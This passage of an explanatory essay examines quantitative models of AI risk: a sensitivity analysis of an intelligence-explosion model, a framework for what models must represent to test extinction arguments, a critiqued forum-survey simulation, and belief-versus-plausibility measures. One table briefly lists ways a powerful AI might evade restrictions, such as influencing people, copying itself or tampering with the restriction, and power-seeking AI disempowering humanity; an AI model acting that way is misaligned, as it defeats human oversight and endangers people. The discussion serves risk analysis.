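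Efficiency growth has the highest Sobol index, at 45%. Research labour growth has an index of 11%, and none of the other four inputs has an index above 2%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Learning all five of the other inputs would remove only 24% of the variance, compared with 45% for efficiency growth. The remaining 31% would disappear only if someone knew both efficiency growth and some of the other inputs. Better data on efficiency growth would therefore help more than better data on any other input, but on average more than half of the variance would remain.

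An input can be very uncertain and still have little effect on the outcome. The estimate of k depends on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and including every task longer than one hour lowers it from 1.31 to 0.52. But k's index is only 2%, because changing k rarely changes the outcome. Even when k is 0.52, the capability returns stay above 1.3 if the other inputs keep their central values.

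### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. Even if the model were exactly right, the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, and they describe past rather than current AI development.

The treatment of efficiency growth shows how much depends on such choices. Tadepalli combined four estimates:

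- 1.17, from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science
- 0.99, from the training of language models
- 0.92, from image recognition
- 0.09, from improvements to language models that help equally at every scale

The price-based estimate gets half the weight because it comes closest to measuring the cost of running AI researchers, and the other three estimates get a sixth each. These weights give a combined estimate of 0.92. Equal weights would give 0.79 and lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92, which is below the threshold.

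The range is also too narrow because Tadepalli set its width by averaging the uncertainty within each of the four estimates, which leaves out the disagreement between them. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is far below the bottom of the range, so the simulation almost never samples it. Including that disagreement would change the 49%, but it would probably make efficiency growth look even more important, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentage.

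The narrow margin also makes policy advice sensitive to errors in the estimate. Tadepalli suggests that a government could try to prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency progress, since at the central estimate a cut of about 6% in the efficiency returns would be enough. If the true value were 2.52, the top of the interval, the cut would have to be about 60%.

### Premises outside the model

An input that never varies has a Sobol index of zero, however important it is. Tadepalli's model holds several things fixed or leaves them out:

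- **Hardware and staff.** The amount of computing power and the number of human researchers stay constant, as the definition of a software intelligence explosion requires.
- **The effect of progress.** A 1% improvement in AI technology always raises efficiency by the same percentage and always shrinks the share of human-only work by the same percentage. The simulation doesn't test this choice of equation.
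- **Experiments.** Computing power only runs AI researchers, so a shortage of it for experiments can't slow them down.
- **Full automation.** People always keep some of the tasks, so the model doesn't cover a company in which AI does all the research.
- **Better judgement than any human's.** An AI that chose research directions better than the best scientists would count only as more efficient at that task.

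Leaving out an uncertainty can change which one ranks as most important. Suppose there is a 50% chance, independent of the six inputs, that a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. (The number is invented, but the evidence from Whitfill and Wu doesn't settle the question.) Explosions would then occur in 24.5% of draws. Learning whether experiments are a bottleneck would remove 32% of the variance, compared with only 15% for learning efficiency growth, so the most important uncertainty would be one that had no index in the original analysis.

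The model also covers only the steps up to an explosion. An argument for catastrophe needs further premises about what AI systems want and what power they could gain, and we can't tell from a result about efficiency whether those premises are more or less important.

### What a model must be able to represent

Before ranking a model's inputs, it's worth checking whether the model can represent the argument. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary dispute about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob replies that it is pointing at the Moon's present position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves.

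A model for testing Bob's argument can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the journey time. If the Moon stands still in the model, trying a thousand different rocket speeds won't reveal the problem with the argument. A model that includes all three can still be inadequate, for example if it leaves out the Moon's diameter, which affects whether a slightly misdirected rocket hits the Moon.

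Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They set out one argument for the claim and ask what a model would need in order to test each step, without taking a position on whether the claim is true.

| Step of the argument | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as happiness and harm that are not built in as ready-made labels | An agent that chooses between actions called "help" and "harm" |
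| A badly specified goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that an agent can alter or take apart almost completely | A virtual conference centre full of objects that do nothing |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI | At least one way round restrictions, such as influencing people, making copies or tampering with the restriction | A copy of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

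Whoever builds or chooses the model must also be trying to describe the real situation. The rules of chess, which are a good model of a chess game, are a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

A rigorous proof would also require experts to work out the best strategies in the model. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world, and each condition in the table seems to make it harder. Testing the claim directly, instead of proving it, could be fatal, and even indirect tests may involve building more and more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

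They don't prove that a manageable model can't meet all the conditions, and the claim they examine assumes an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. Such an AI may never exist. They also accept that researchers might learn something by splitting the question into smaller ones. Tadepalli's model suits that approach. It contains no people who could die, so its results don't bear directly on extinction, but it tests one premise of the argument from rapid progress.

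### An earlier simulation and its critics

In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, tried to simulate the whole case for catastrophe. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's six-step argument. Each of 5,000 runs picked one answer at random for each step, usually from different people, and multiplied the six together.

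The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI came out below 3% in about half of the runs and above 35% in 7.6% of them. Low results are common because a single low answer is enough to produce them. An answer of 10% at one step reduces the total tenfold, and an answer of 100% at another step can't raise it again. Among the steps towards losing control, the answer on whether an AI seeking power could go on to disempower humanity best separated low-risk runs from high-risk ones, which suggests investigating that question.

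Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a third prize in a contest but noted that its judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries. Critics raised three main problems.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which here gives low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. Ross, a commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, objected with an example in which someone wins a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so a sensible gambler would treat it as 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. An ordinary average of Bates's runs gives 9.65%, about six times the headline figure. Bates replied that the spread of results matters more than any average, because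 a low-risk world and a high-risk world require different precautions.

Mixing answers from different people can also make the average total too low. Suppose one person gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we pick each step's answer at random from the two people, the average total is only 2.6%. Mixing makes sense if people's answers to different steps are unrelated, but someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the rest for the same reason. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the average rose from about 10% to about 17%.

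Erik Jenner objected to the model's structure because requiring six things to go wrong before a catastrophe tends to give low results. He accepted that a careful person could still get reasonable figures from it, but a survey would probably include people who prefer moderate numbers or forget to update, two of the mistakes Yudkowsky described. He expected the same survey to give far higher, equally misleading results if the model offered many routes to catastrophe. A better analysis would use several models and give each a weight. Bates later changed the structure to include the possibility that researchers solve AI alignment before a catastrophe can occur, and this change alone lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%.

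The ranges in Bates's simulation describe how much 42 people disagreed, not how strong the evidence was. If all 42 had shared a mistaken assumption, the simulation would have shown very little uncertainty about it.

### Separating ignorance from chance

A simulation treats not knowing a number the same way as not knowing how a die will land. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), which discusses the limits of "linear" models of AI risk, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to put numbers on a similar distinction.

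The die in the earlier example has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Lohn assigns 1/6 to evidence for rolling a star, 2/6 to evidence against it and 3/6 to ignorance. Belief in an outcome is the evidence for it, here 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it, here 4/6, so the gap between the two is ignorance. To get a single probability, Lohn ignores the unseen sides and divides the evidence for a star by the total evidence for and against it, which gives 1/3.

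The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge, and a policymaker would probably want to know which one it describes. A 25% chance of catastrophe might mean 25% evidence for it, 75% against it and no ignorance, or it might mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance.

Lohn applies this to the concerned participants and sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose forecasts of 25% and 0.1% differed by a factor of 250. The two groups could in principle have had the same belief:

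| | Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned participants | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much is unknown. But nobody asked them for such figures, and Lohn thinks their written reasons point to a real difference in belief as well. Lohn recommends asking experts not just the usual question of how probable the catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

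Combining experts' answers is difficult. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to a catastrophe. If they treat the rest as ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that the methods can produce strange results and that experts who give these figures are still trying to quantify the unknowable.

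Even so, belief and plausibility are a useful check on a simulation. Tadepalli drew σ evenly from 0 to 0.83, although nobody has measured it. If we refused to treat any value in the six ranges as likelier than another, the ranges would allow both an explosion and no explosion, so the belief in an explosion would be zero and its plausibility 100%. That goes too far, since the evidence does favour some values over others, but it shows that the 49% depends on judgements about which values within the ranges are likely. Anyone who uses the figure has to accept those judgements too.
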